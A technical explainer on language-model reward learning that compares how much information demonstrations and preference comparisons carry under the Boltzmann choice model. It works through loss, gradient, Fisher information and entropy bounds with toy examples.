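# How choice-set size and text length weight demonstrations against preference comparisons in language-model reward learning

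## Demonstrations and comparisons as choices from sets of different size

Reward learning methods infer what people want from a machine by observing the choices they make. Rules for scoring behaviour are hard to write for anything as open-ended as conversation, so engineers collect human feedback and fit a reward function that gives higher numbers to the behaviour people favour. For a language model, the behaviour is a text that answers a prompt, so the reward function takes a prompt and a text and returns a single number. Developers then train the model to produce texts with high reward.

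Most of the data comes as demonstrations or comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, illustrates both with a student who wants to know how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer tells the student to apologise, explain the delay and name a new date. The other begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." If an expert writes the polite answer and nobody records an alternative, the answer is a demonstration. If a judge sees both answers and marks the polite one as better, the judgement is a comparison. The same advice can enter the data either way, and the only difference is whether the record includes a rejected alternative.

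Large datasets of both demonstrations and comparisons exist, and a model may produce the data instead of a person. UltraChat, a public set of demonstrations, contains 774,000 machine-generated training dialogues. UltraFeedback contains 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 supplied the preference labels.

Developers usually train on demonstrations first and on comparisons afterwards. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, note that this works well in practice but that the second stage may erase information found only in the demonstrations. The alternative is to fit one reward to both kinds of data at once, which requires a common account of how a single demonstrated text and a preference between two texts each provide evidence about the reward.

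### The Boltzmann choice model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied such an account, with robots in mind. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice. The person picks an option $c$ from a choice set $\mathcal{C}$, and tends to pick options with higher reward:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

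This is the Boltzmann choice model. The sum in the denominator, the partition function, runs over every option in the set and makes the probabilities add up to one. The full formalism, reward-rational choice, also includes a "grounding function" that translates an option into the behaviour it stands for. A robot needs this function to interpret a shove or the use of its off switch, but it is unnecessary when the options are themselves texts.

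The number $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. Suppose the polite answer about the email has a reward one unit higher than the curt one. At $\beta = 0$, a judge picks between them at random. The judge picks the polite answer 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, this percentage approaches 100%.

Reward and $\beta$ enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all probabilities unchanged. With one kind of feedback, $\beta$ therefore only sets the units of the reward. But when two kinds of feedback share a reward, the ratio of their $\beta$s affects how much each kind influences the learned reward.

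Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model from the idea of a person who settles for good enough. They assume only that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some fixed amount, and take the maximum-entropy distribution, which builds in no further assumption. A larger shortfall means a lower $\beta$. For pairs, the same probabilities also result if a person perceives each option's reward with independent Gumbel-distributed noise and picks whichever looks higher.

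People also make systematic errors that random noise can't reproduce. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites framing effects and loss aversion, among others, and argues for richer models of bounded rationality. These errors are a good reason to doubt that a fitted reward accurately represents human values. They matter less for the balance between demonstrations and comparisons, because the standard training losses use the Boltzmann formula whether or not people behave that way.

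### Two texts against all texts

For a comparison the choice set has two members, the texts $y_1$ and $y_2$ that the judge saw. The formula shrinks to

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(y_1))}{\exp(\beta\, r(y_1)) + \exp(\beta\, r(y_2))} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two rewards matters. No other text appears.

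For a demonstration nobody shows the writer a menu. Jeon and colleagues suppose that the writer nonetheless picks from an implicit one, which contains everything the person could have produced. Write $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of all texts, and the probability of a demonstration $y$ is

$$P(y \text{ written}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(y))}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \exp(\beta\, r(y'))}$$

The denominator now includes the curt answer, the polite answer with one comma moved, an unrelated recipe, and a vast amount of gibberish. To make the demonstration likely, the reward must score it highly relative to all of these texts combined. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller may misspecify an implicit choice set, because nobody observes it, and so infer a worse reward. The rest of this section assumes that a writer chooses among all texts, without examining whether that is true.

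This pairing of choice sets has become standard. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it unchanged, with two options for a comparison and all trajectories for a demonstration. Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models and observe that the two formulas would be identical if only two responses were possible. On this account, a demonstration differs from a comparison only in the size and content of its choice set.

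To combine them, Jeon and colleagues assume that once the reward is given, each observation is independent of the others. The probability of a whole data set of $n$ choices is then a product:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta_i\, r(c_i))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp(\beta_i\, r(c))}$$

Each observation has its own choice set $\mathcal{C}_i$ and coefficient $\beta_i$. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood turns the product over observations into a sum, with one term for each demonstration and one for each comparison. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the reward that maximizes this sum.

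*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work mostly either left out the coefficient $\beta_i$, which sets it to one, or fixed a single value for every type of feedback. Both choices amount to assuming that people are exactly as sensitive to quality when they write as when they judge. When two texts' rewards differ by $\Delta$ and $\beta$ is shared, the odds that a judge comparing them picks the better one are $e^{\beta\Delta}$ to one. The odds that a writer giving a demonstration produces the better one rather than the worse are the same, because the two probabilities have the same denominator and it cancels. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 2, both odds are about 7.4 to one.

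Using the same coefficient $\beta$ for demonstrations and comparisons is a strong assumption. A person can pick the better of two emails in a few seconds, but writing a good one takes skill. Ghosal and colleagues suggest a higher $\beta$ for comparisons wherever they are the easier task. Brown and colleagues ask for equal coefficients only when both the type and the source of the feedback are the same, as with two comparisons by one person.

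A joint objective often also has data weights. In the version that Zeng and colleagues present, one constant multiplies the log-likelihood of the demonstrations and another multiplies that of the comparisons. Giving the demonstrations a data weight of 2 has the same effect as including each one twice. Doubling $\beta$ for the demonstrations also changes the balance between the two sources, but it does so by changing the model of the writer, who is now assumed to avoid poor texts more reliably.

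### How a language model assigns probability to a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text $y$ of $T$ tokens, in answer to prompt $x$, is the product of those steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

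Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give an example in which the prompt is "The color of the sky" and the model adds "is" and then "blue". If, for illustration, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "blue" 0.6, the continuation has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the negative log-probabilities of the two steps, 0.11 and 0.51, add up to 0.62. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit, the unit for base-two logarithms, is 0.693 nats.

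Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the model to give demonstrations high probability. Its loss on one demonstration is the negative log-probability of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

This step-by-step construction avoids a sum that no computer can carry out. With a reward that scores finished texts, the partition function for a demonstration is a sum over all texts, and Brown and colleagues name this as a reason the demonstration formula is so hard to use in practice. A language model instead normalises over the vocabulary at each position, which takes 200 sums of 100,000 terms for a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. The probabilities of complete texts then add up to one without further normalisation.

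The SFT loss has no reward in it, at least on its face. One comes into view through the way developers normally use a reward. They look for the model that earns the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, multiplied by a KL coefficient $\kappa$. This problem has an exact solution:

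$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\kappa)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is again a partition function over all texts. The expression is the Boltzmann model with $1/\kappa$ in place of $\beta$, except that each text is weighted by its probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward shows that $r(x,y)$ equals $\kappa \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

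Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts this expression into the comparison formula. The prompt's term is the same for both texts and cancels, and $Z(x)$ disappears with it. For a comparison in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

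Papers on DPO write $\beta$ for this coefficient, which can be confused with the rationality coefficient. For example, suppose $\kappa$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the polite email and halved that of the curt one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 times the logarithm of 4, or 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 before training to 0.63.

The same expression turns the SFT loss into a demonstration likelihood. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reaches a similar view by another derivation, and treats ordinary SFT as a special case of the search for an implicit reward that DPO also carries out. The two losses assume equal noise in demonstrations and comparisons only when $\kappa$ is 1. The DPO loss leaves the reward gap unscaled, which gives the judges a rationality coefficient $\beta$ of 1, while the SFT loss divides the same reward by $\kappa$, which gives the writers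 a $\beta$ of $1/\kappa$, or 10 when $\kappa = 0.1$.

### The size of the two sets

Llama 3, the model Zeng and colleagues use as their example, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. If we round this to 100,000 for simplicity, an answer of 200 tokens, a fairly long paragraph, has 100,000 possibilities at each position, so there are $10^{1000}$ possible answers. Numbers this large are easier to handle as logarithms. The log-size of a choice set is also the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the options.

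| Choice set | Options | Log-size (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts | 2 | 0.69 |
| One token | 100,000 | 11.5 |
| All texts of 20 tokens | $10^{100}$ | 230 |
| All texts of 200 tokens | $10^{1000}$ | 2,303 |

These figures depend almost entirely on text length. Llama 3's larger vocabulary would raise the last one only to about 2,352, and including shorter texts would add about a hundred-thousandth of a nat.

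A trained language model gives tokens very unequal probabilities. Suppose its loss on a demonstration averages 1 nat per token, roughly the uncertainty of a guess among three equally likely tokens. Over 200 tokens the loss is 200 nats, so the model gives that exact text a probability of about $10^{-87}$. A model can still fit well with a probability this low, because there are very many good ways to write a polite email, and even a model that matched the writers perfectly would have to divide its probability among them.

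The loss on a comparison is much smaller than the loss on a demonstration. A model that gives each of the two texts a 50% chance of winning has a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the winner a 90% chance, and only 4.6 if it gave the winner 1%. In a plain sum of losses, one demonstration contributes as much as 289 comparisons at 50%.

Training responds to how a loss changes as the reward changes, and a large loss can be almost flat. So a larger choice set or a larger loss may not give demonstrations more influence over the reward than comparisons.

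## Why the spread of rewards matters and the number of options does not

Besides its loss, every observation has a gradient and a Fisher information, which determine its effect on the fitted reward. The gradient is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with a reward parameter, and it sets the direction and size of the training step the observation causes. The Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, so it measures how quickly the fit worsens as a parameter moves away from its best value. Information from independent observations adds up. If the model of people's choices is right and data are plentiful, the standard error of an estimate is one over the square root of the total information, so a total of 400 gives a standard error of 0.05.

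The loss can grow enormously while the gradient and the information stay exactly where they were.

### Copying every option

Suppose a writer can set any text in one of $m$ fonts, and the reward ignores fonts. The writer now picks a text in a font, from a choice set $m$ times as large as before. Every exponentiated reward appears $m$ times in the partition function, so the log-probability of a demonstration $y$ becomes

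$$\log P(y) = \beta\, r(y) - \log \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \exp(\beta\, r(y')) - \log m$$

With $m$ fonts instead of one, the loss on each demonstration is higher by $\log m$, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand fonts. But $\log m$ doesn't depend on the reward parameters, so the gradient and curvature are unchanged, and the same reward still fits best.

The number of options in a comparison can also be inflated. If a judge chooses between two texts, each available in $5 \times 10^{999}$ fonts, the choice set has $10^{1000}$ options, as many as there are 200-token answers, and a model that rates the two texts equally has a loss of 2,303 nats. But the choice shows only which text the judge preferred, so a choice set of this size may be no more informative about the reward than an ordinary comparison.

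This argument holds only if every option has the same number of copies. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two equally good routes to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right, almost identical to the first, the probability of going left falls to 0.25. An option with $m_c$ copies behaves as though $\log m_c$ had been added to its scaled reward $\beta\, r(c)$. This bonus cancels if it is the same for all options, but otherwise it shifts the probabilities and therefore the gradient.

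People don't seem to choose as the Boltzmann model predicts, at least on a map. In an online experiment by Bobu and colleagues, 37 participants chose among one left-hand route and three similar right-hand ones, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%, based on how often a separate group had gone left when there was only one good route on each side. A rival model that gives less weight to similar options predicted 47.5%, which was compatible with the data. This is a small study of paths on a grid, and writing an email is a different task, but it suggests that the composition of a choice set is a bigger concern than its size.

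### Improbable observations and likelihood ratios

Bobu and colleagues also claim that Boltzmann inference learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region of the choice set and too much from one in a sparse region. The excess learning from sparse regions may seem to be due to surprise, since a text from such a region was unlikely to come up and so ought to produce a large update.

That explanation fails, because an update depends on a ratio of probabilities. For two candidate rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, Bayes' rule gives

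$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid y)}{P(r_2 \mid y)} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)} \times \frac{P(y \mid r_1)}{P(y \mid r_2)}$$

A demonstration with probability $2 \times 10^{-87}$ under $r_1$ and $10^{-87}$ under $r_2$ doubles the odds in favour of $r_1$. A judge's verdict with probability 0.8 under $r_1$ and 0.4 under $r_2$ also doubles them. The two are equally strong evidence, even though the demonstration is far less probable, because only the ratio of the probabilities affects the odds. Any factor that both candidates share, such as the $1/m$ from the fonts, cancels in that ratio.

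Crowding can still change the update if it changes the partition function by different factors under the two candidate rewards. Suppose a writer can choose between one polite email and nine interchangeable curt ones. The exponentiated reward is 3 for the polite email and 1 for each curt one under $r_1$, and 1 for the polite email and 3 for each curt one under $r_2$. The writer produces the polite email. If the nine curt emails count as a single option, the polite email has probability 3/4 under $r_1$ and 1/4 under $r_2$, so the odds shift by a factor of 3 in favour of $r_1$. If all ten emails count separately, the probabilities are 3/12 and 1/28, and the factor rises to 7. If the writer had produced a curt email instead, the odds would have shifted in favour of $r_2$, and counting the emails separately would have lowered the factor from 3 to about 1.3.

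A variant of this example adds a third kind of answer, a single text that declines to help, and changes the candidate rewards. Under $r_1$ the polite and curt texts all score 3 and the refusal scores 1, while under $r_2$ the polite and curt texts all score 1 and the refusal scores 3. The writer again produces the polite email, the only one of its kind. The odds shift towards $r_1$ by a factor of 2.1 with grouping and 1.3 without it. Here the Boltzmann model learns less from a demonstration in a sparse region, because the candidate that favours the polite email also favours the many curt ones. The claim is therefore a tendency, and whether it holds in a given case depends on how the candidate rewards score the crowded group.

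### The gradient for any choice set

A training step doesn't compare two candidate rewards. It nudges the parameters of one. Write $g(c)$ for the reward gradient of option $c$, meaning the amount by which the reward of $c$ changes per unit change in the parameters, and $p(c)$ for the model's probability of choosing it. The logarithm of the Boltzmann probability has two terms. The first, $\beta\, r(c)$, has derivative $\beta\, g(c)$. The second is minus the log of the partition function, and its derivative is minus $\beta$ times the average of $g$ over the choice set, with each option counting in proportion to its probability. Together they give

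$$\nabla \log P(c) = \beta \Big( g(c) - \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} p(c')\, g(c') \Big)$$

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2025) derives this formula for a choice among any number of options when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The reward gradient is then the list of features, and the formula subtracts the average features from those of the chosen option.

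The gradient does not depend directly on the number of options. Adding a billion recipes that nobody would send to a professor hardly changes the average reward gradient under the model if their combined probability is negligible. Giving each option $m$ copies divides its probability among them and leaves the average unchanged. The gradient is large when the chosen option's reward responds to the parameters very differently from the rewards of the options the model expected.

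For a comparison the average has two terms. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the winner $y_w$ beats the loser $y_l$. Then the average is $p\, g(y_w) + (1-p)\, g(y_l)$, and subtracting it from $g(y_w)$ leaves

$$\nabla \log P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \beta\, (1-p)\, \big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks a comparison's effect on the fitted reward as $p$, the predicted probability of the eventual winner, rises. The factor is 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, 0.1 at 90%, and 0.01 at 99%. Because of this saturation, a verdict that the fitted reward already predicts with near certainty barely changes the fit.

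Saturation applies only to verdicts that match the model's prediction. If the judge picks the text to which the model gave a 1% chance, the factor is 0.99 and the pair has almost its full effect on the fit. A fit with many saturated comparisons is therefore sensitive to occasional unexpected verdicts. Under the Boltzmann model, these are as rare as the predictions imply. But a judge who clicks the wrong button one time in twenty will produce them far more often, and each will pull the estimated reward difference towards zero.

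Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, give the corresponding gradients for language models. Their demonstration term raises the reward of the expert's text and lowers the reward of a text the model generates, which stands in for the average over the choice set. Only their comparison term is multiplied by a factor like $1-p$.

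A demonstration gradient doesn't need such a factor to settle down. Even at a perfect fit, each new demonstration differs from the average text and so pushes the parameters, but these pushes cancel over many demonstrations. Comparison gradients also cancel on average at a perfect fit, since the many small pushes from expected preferences balance the few large ones from unexpected preferences. The two kinds of data then differ in how widely their gradients scatter around zero.

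### Information as variance

When the model of the choices is right, the variance of the gradient equals the expected curvature, so the scatter is the Fisher information. For one parameter and one choice,

$$I = \beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}_{p}(g) = \beta^2 \left( \sum_{c} p(c)\, g(c)^2 - \Big(\sum_{c} p(c)\, g(c)\Big)^2 \right)$$

With several parameters, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which Schacht and colleagues also derive. A choice is informative about a parameter if changing that parameter would change the rewards of the options that are likely under the model by different amounts. If every option's reward would rise by the same amount, the choice probabilities wouldn't change, and adding more options wouldn't help.

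Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. The reward is unknown and has separate weights for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the comparison gives evidence about the rug but not about the goal, since both paths reach it. A demonstrated path that ends at the goal does give evidence about the goal, because its choice set includes paths that end elsewhere.

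For a pair, the variance is $\beta^2\, p(1-p)\,(g(y_1) - g(y_2))^2$. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this formula, with $\beta$ equal to 1 and a matrix in place of the squared difference, to choose which pairs of language-model answers annotators should compare. The two answers should have very different features, but the outcome should be uncertain. They give the example of a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, where the outcome is so predictable that it reveals little about either player's strength. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 when one side has a 99% chance of winning, so the lopsided comparison has about 4% of the information of an even one with the same difference in features.

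The two parts of the formula usually have opposing effects, because texts that differ a lot in their features tend to have very different rewards, which makes the outcome predictable.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies the same calculation to the reward gap between two texts. Each judgement provides information of $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, which is at most $\beta^2/4$. With $\beta = 1$, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 400 judgements of that pair. If the judges are half as attentive ($\beta = 0.5$), the minimum is 1,600.

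Fisher information is the natural measure of a data source's influence on a joint fit because it determines the source's weight. Suppose the demonstrations alone give one estimate of a parameter and the comparisons alone give another nearby. The maximum likelihood estimate from both together is close to the average of the two, weighted by each source's total information. If the demonstrations have 99 times the information of the comparisons, the joint estimate is only one hundredth of the way from the demonstrations' estimate to the comparisons' estimate.

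That statement relies on large samples and a correct model, and neither is guaranteed. Some evidence suggests that the quantity also matters in practice. Schacht and colleagues used an approximation of it to choose which images to show a user simulated by GPT-4.1-mini. After 50 rounds, the fitted preferences predicted 60% of held-out choices, compared with 51% after random questions. These figures are averages over ten visual styles, and random questions did better on three of them.

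### A worked example

A toy case can be computed exactly. A text has $T$ positions, each holding +1 or −1, so there are $2^T$ possible texts. Each position is like a small decision in the email to the professor, such as whether to apologise, with +1 for the better option. The reward is $\theta$ times the sum of the values, where $\theta$ is the only unknown, and $\beta$ is 1 for both writers and judges. The results below are calculated from the formulas above, not measured on real texts.

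Take a demonstration first. Since the reward adds up over positions, the partition function factorises into $(e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta})^T$. The writer in effect makes $T$ independent choices and picks +1 each time with probability $e^{\theta}/(e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta})$, which is 73% at $\theta = 0.5$. The reward gradient of a text is the sum of its positions. Each position contributes a variance of $1 - \tanh^2\theta$, better known as $\mathrm{sech}^2\theta$, so

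$$I_{\text{demonstration}} = T\, \mathrm{sech}^2\theta$$

For a comparison, draw two texts at random, with every position a fair coin flip, and let $D$ be the difference between their sums. The judge prefers the first text with probability $p = \sigma(\theta D)$. On average over pairs,

$$I_{\text{comparison}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, D^2\, p(1-p) \,\big]$$

At $\theta = 0$ the writer and the judge both choose at random, so every $p$ is one half. The average of $D^2$ is then $2T$, and the comparison's information is $T/2$. The demonstration's information is $T$, exactly that of two comparisons, whatever the length.

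With $T = 1{,}000$, the writer chooses among about $10^{301}$ texts and the judge between two. The demonstration's loss is 693 nats, a thousand times the comparison's 0.69. These losses don't show the factor of two in information. If the texts had another thousand positions that the reward ignored, the demonstration's loss would double, but its information would stay at 1,000.

Away from zero the two kinds of data behave very differently.

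| $\theta$ | $T$ | Information, demonstration | Information, random comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 990 | 22 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 79 | 0.65 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 786 | 0.23 | 3,400 |

At $\theta = 0.5$, a developer would need about 120 comparisons to match the weight of one demonstration for texts of 100 positions, and about 3,400 for texts of 1,000. These figures assume random pairs, and a developer who chooses pairs well can need far fewer.

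Saturation causes the collapse. The difference $D$ between two random texts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2T}$, or about 14 when $T$ is 100. At $\theta = 0.5$, a difference of 14 is a reward gap of 7, and the judge picks the better text 999 times in 1,000. Because the result is so predictable, comparing such a pair provides little information. Nearly all the information comes from pairs with similar rewards.

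In longer texts, fewer pairs have similar rewards. At $T = 100$, 56% of random pairs have a reward gap of 5 or less, and at $T = 1{,}000$ only 19% do. For long texts this share falls as $T^{-1/2}$, because the spread of reward gaps grows as $\sqrt{T}$ while the range of informative gaps stays fixed. The information in a comparison therefore also shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$. Since the information in a demonstration grows as $T$, the ratio of a demonstration's information to a comparison's grows roughly as $T^{1.5}$.

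The exact constant comes from replacing the average over pairs by an integral. For long texts the ratio approaches

$$\frac{I_{\text{demonstration}}}{I_{\text{comparison}}} \approx 1.08\; \theta^3\, \mathrm{sech}^2\theta\;\, T^{1.5}$$

At $\theta = 0.5$ this gives 3,350 for $T = 1{,}000$, close to the exact value, and 106 for $T = 100$, which is still somewhat low. The ratio depends on $\theta$ as well as length. When $\theta$ is small, the ratio stays near 2 until the texts are long enough for typical reward gaps to reach a few units, which is why the row for $\theta = 0.1$ and $T = 10$ looks so much like the rows for $\theta = 0$.

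The demonstration does not saturate in this way because the alternatives that carry most of the weight are about as good as it is. At $\theta = 0.5$ and $T = 100$, a demonstration's positions sum to 46 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. A typical random text has a sum near zero, so its reward is lower by 23. A choice between those two texts would be as saturated as any comparison, but random texts have almost no weight in the average over the choice set. Among the texts that do have weight, the writer's choice remains uncertain at all hundred positions.

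Demonstrations do lose information if people are good enough. At $\theta = 3$ a writer gets each position right 99.8% of the time, and a demonstration of 100 positions has an information of about 1, down from 100. A random comparison then has an information of only 0.001. The two differ because a writer's uncertainty depends on the reward at stake in a single position, whereas a judge's depends on the gap in reward between two whole texts. So the growth with length depends on the assumption that rewards add up over positions.

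In the same example, the three quantities from the start of the section differ. The values below are for $T = 100$, with losses averaged over the outcomes the model predicts and the gradient's size given as a root mean square.

| $\theta$ | Quantity | Demonstration | Random comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loss (nats) | 69 | 0.69 | 100 |
| 0 | Gradient size | 10 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 0 | Fisher information | 100 | 50 | 2 |
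| 0.5 | Loss (nats) | 58 | 0.18 | 330 |
| 0.5 | Gradient size | 8.9 | 0.81 | 11 |
| 0.5 | Fisher information | 79 | 0.65 | 120 |

At a perfect fit, the information is the mean square of the gradient, so the information ratio is the square of the gradient ratio. At $\theta = 0.5$, demonstrations produce gradients 11 times as large as comparisons do. The steps partly cancel, though, and after many of them the demonstrations constrain the estimate 120 times as strongly. The loss ratio overstates the demonstrations' weight in both cases, by a factor of 50 in the first and less than 3 in the second, so no fixed correction would make it useful.

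### The one-bit ceiling

Demonstrations and comparisons can also be measured by how many bits of information they give about the reward. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its answer can't reduce uncertainty about the reward by more than one bit on average, whatever the question. A particular answer may reduce it by more. If an answer had a 99% chance under one candidate reward and a 1% chance under another, seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 99. But someone who could already predict that answer learns little from it, and the average over both outcomes stays below one bit. Telling a thousand candidate rewards apart with certainty therefore takes at least ten comparisons.

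A demonstration picks one member of its choice set, so it can provide at most the logarithm of the set's size in information. That limit is $T$ bits in the toy example and 3,322 bits for a 200-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000. By this measure, one demonstration could replace thousands of comparisons.

The number of options limits how much information a choice can carry about the reward, but it does not determine how much it actually carries. Xing proves this for comparisons. A judge who ignores the texts and flips a coin produces labels with the maximum entropy of one bit each, but they contain no information about the reward. Similarly, someone who types at random produces 3,322 bits of entropy but no information about what people want. Offering the writer a thousand fonts would raise the limit for a demonstration by ten bits without revealing anything more about the reward.

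The amount of information delivered also depends on what is unknown. If texts have 100 positions, as before, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, there is only one bit to learn. A demonstration delivers almost all of it, because its sum will be near 46 if $\theta$ is 0.5 and near −46 if $\theta$ is −0.5. A comparison of two random texts delivers 0.74 bits on average. The demonstration therefore delivers only about 1.3 times as much information as the comparison, although its ceiling is 100 bits and the comparison's is one bit.

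Suppose instead that $\theta$ is either 0.5 or 0.6, so the direction is known but not how strongly the reward favours the better text. A demonstration now gives about an eighth of a bit of information and a random comparison about a thousandth, which is close to the ratio predicted from the Fisher information. The comparison gives so little because both values of $\theta$ predict the same winner in almost every pair. A saturated comparison is therefore good evidence about the direction while that is still unknown, but poor evidence about the strength.

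Xing finds a related split in real judgements, though in a visual task rather than with texts. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer contained 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time taken to answer contained 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, several hundred times as much as the answer.

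## When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

Demonstrations don't always carry more information than comparisons, even when writers and judges share the same β. Ghosal and colleagues found this in a simulation and called it surprising, because a demonstration is chosen from a much larger set and so seems bound to reveal more.

Ghosal and colleagues' test world is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. The reward gives each colour a value, and the learning algorithm starts with about 1,000 candidate rewards. It can query a simulated person for a demonstration of a route from a given starting tile or a comparison of any two routes. For each type of feedback, they looked for the query with the highest information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward. The best comparison had a higher gain than the best demonstration at low β and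 a lower gain at high β.

This result compares the best queries of each type, not typical ones. A demonstration query specifies only where the person starts, which leaves the algorithm little to optimise. A comparison query specifies both routes, so the algorithm can search for an informative pair. We therefore can't infer from this result how informative random pairs are.

### Uninformative options

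Ghosal and colleagues explain the low-β result with a small model in which many options reveal little about the reward. The version below has the same structure but uses emails and made-up numbers.

A reader either likes formal emails or dislikes them, with equal probability, and the writer knows which. The writer chooses one of 22 emails to send, of which one is very formal, one is very informal, ten are slightly formal and ten are slightly informal. The two extreme emails have a reward of 2 if they suit the reader and −2 if they don't. The mild ones have a reward of 1 or −1.

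At β = 1, the writer sends a mild email 80% of the time because there are twenty of them. A mild email gives 0.47 bits about the reader's taste and an extreme one gives 0.87, so a demonstration gives 0.55 bits on average. A judge who compares the two extreme emails can't choose a mild one, so the verdict always gives 0.87 bits. In this version, the comparison gives more information on average than the demonstration at every β above zero.

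Demonstrations can be more informative than comparisons when the developer doesn't know what to ask about. Suppose there are ten possible matters of taste, such as formality, length and humour, and the reader cares about only one. Each matter has its own 22 emails, and an email about any matter the reader doesn't care about has a reward of 0.1. A comparison of the formality extremes is then wasted nine times in ten. At very low β it still gives about three times as much information as a demonstration, because a nearly random writer also picks the relevant matter only one time in ten, and then usually with a mild email. At very high β the writer almost always sends the single best email. That email identifies one of twenty candidate tastes, which gives 4.3 bits of information, while a comparison can give at most one. When Ghosal and colleagues plotted their own version of the model, demonstrations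 overtook comparisons at a β of about 1.

### A ceiling that a comparison can reach

With a single unknown parameter, a general argument explains the low-β result. Fisher information is proportional to the variance of the reward gradient, and a variance can never exceed a quarter of the squared range, a result known as Popoviciu's inequality. The reason is that no value lies further than half the range from the midpoint, and the mean squared distance from the average is never larger than the mean squared distance from the midpoint. If the gradients of the options span a range $R$, then

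$$I = \beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}_p(g) \le \frac{\beta^2 R^2}{4}$$

This ceiling holds for a set of two options and for a set of $10^{1000}$.

A comparison between the options with the highest and lowest gradients has information $\beta^2\, p(1-p)\, R^2$. When the judge is equally likely to pick either option, this equals $\beta^2 R^2/4$, the most information a demonstration from the whole set can have, however large the set is. A demonstration usually has less because most of its probability goes to options between the extremes.

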